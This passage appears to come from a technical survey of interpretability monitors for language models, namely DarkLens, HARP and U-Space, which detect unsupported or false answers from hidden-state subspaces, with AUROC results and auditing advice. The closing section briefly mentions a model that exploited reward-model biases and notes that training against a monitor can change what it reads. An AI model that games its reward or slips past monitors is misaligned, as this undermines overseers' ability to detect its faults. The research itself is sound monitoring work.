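The experiments on copying suggested that the dark subspace helps a model to use the text in front of it. Kuleshova and colleagues turned this into a monitor called DarkLens, which looks for statements that the supplied document doesn't support. Its main ingredient is the dark component's share of the state's length,

D = ‖P h‖ / ‖h‖

where P keeps only the part of the state in the dark subspace. A small D suggests that the model is making little use of the document.

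The other ingredient, which comes from an earlier detector called ReDeEP, measures how much each MLP changes the prediction of the logit lens. A large change suggests that the model is relying on what it learned in training. If K is the sum of these changes over a chosen set of layers, the score for a token is

α K − β D

with positive weights α and β. DarkLens averages this over the answer, and a high score means that the answer is probably unsupported. It therefore combines a measurement that vocabulary lenses miss with one that depends on a vocabulary lens.

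Kuleshova and colleagues compared DarkLens with twelve other detectors on six models, using long answers to questions (MS MARCO) and two kinds of news summary (CNN/DM and XSum). Each cell gives the AUROC of DarkLens, then that of the best of the other detectors.

| Model | MS MARCO | CNN/DM | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.66 / 0.65 | 0.66 / 0.69 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.58 / 0.63 | 0.65 / 0.65 |
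| Llama-2-13B | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.59 / 0.57 | 0.66 / 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | – | 0.65 / 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | – | – | 0.71 / 0.69 |
| Gemma-3-4b | – | – | 0.71 / 0.62 |

DarkLens came first in eight of the twelve comparisons, tied in two and lost in two. It lost both times to a measure of uncertainty in the token probabilities, which needs no access to internal states. Most of its leads are only 0.01 or 0.02, while its own scores typically varied by 0.02 to 0.07 between runs. But DarkLens was at or near the top in most comparisons, while the best rival changed from one to the next. None of the detectors is accurate enough to rely on alone. A detector with an AUROC of 0.71 ranks an unsupported answer above a supported one only 71% of the time.

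For Llama-2-7B on MS MARCO, D alone reached an AUROC of 0.72. When Kuleshova and colleagues replaced the dark subspace with an equally large one, the AUROC fell to 0.50 for a subspace from the middle of W_U's spectrum and 0.52 for a random one. The other three combinations of model and test also dropped close to chance. So the dark subspace contains a signal about the use of context that a typical subspace of that size doesn't.

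Its value varies between models, as did the effect of the dark swaps on copying. In Llama-3.1-8B on XSum, D alone scored 0.61, the logit-lens ingredient alone scored 0.65, and the two together also scored 0.65.

DarkLens uses no trained classifier, but Kuleshova and colleagues used a small validation set to choose the layer, the size of the dark subspace and the weights. It measures faithfulness to the document, not truth, so an answer that accurately repeats the document's false claims passes.

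*HARP* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) had already used the same end of the spectrum to detect false answers. It feeds the coordinates of the dark component, rather than just its length, into a small neural network trained on labelled answers. The dark component has about 5% as many coordinates as the full state. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, HARP reached an AUROC of 0.928 for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.929 for Llama-3.1-8B. The best competing methods reached 0.853 and 0.763 respectively.

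Most of those methods don't learn from labelled answers, so the comparison favours HARP. A better control replaced the weakest singular directions with randomly chosen ones and trained the detector in the same way. On another question set, NQ Open, this lowered the AUROC from 0.840 to 0.676 for Qwen and from 0.894 to 0.595 for Llama. The weakest directions are therefore more informative than the same number of random ones. But Hu and colleagues did not report a detector that used the whole state, so it is unclear whether using only these directions works better than an ordinary probe.

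Part of a model's hidden state has been called the "reasoning subspace" because the unembedding matrix discards it. The evidence doesn't justify that name, since a detector can find signs of a wrong answer there even if the reasoning that produced the answer took place along other directions.

*U-Space* (2026) starts instead with vocabulary words that express doubt or certainty. It maps their directions in W_U back into the residual stream and uses the contrasts between them to define a small subspace. Projecting each token's state onto this subspace gives a map of the model's uncertainty that people can read directly. The method covers only kinds of uncertainty that resemble what those words express, so it might miss the effect of entropy neurons, which lower confidence without favouring any word.

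### Choosing and checking a monitor

The best layer to read depends on the monitor and the property. The J-lens is most useful in the middle layers, while the dark share works best at around 80% of a model's depth and gets worse near the end. For the model that exploited reward models, the output of an NLA trained just before the middle layer mentioned the biases as a known phenomenon. The output of one trained two thirds of the way through mentioned only specific habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. An auditor who reads a single layer should first check that the property is detectable there in a case where the answer is known.

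Lenses miss features that don't resemble words, so it makes sense to also run probes on the whole state. Restricting the probes to the component that W_U reads strongly would remove the signals that DarkLens and HARP use. Lenses and NLAs are still useful because they can reveal problems nobody thought to label. Training a model against any of these monitors may change what that monitor can read.

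When a monitor's alarm matters, an auditor should remove or swap the feature that triggered it over several layers and check whether the behaviour changes more than it does after an equally large change along other directions.

Researchers looking for important features in a model often apply W_U to each direction and discard those whose top tokens make no sense. This filter would have removed some of Nadaf's most effective function vectors, so a meaningless projection is a reason to test a feature by intervention rather than discard it.
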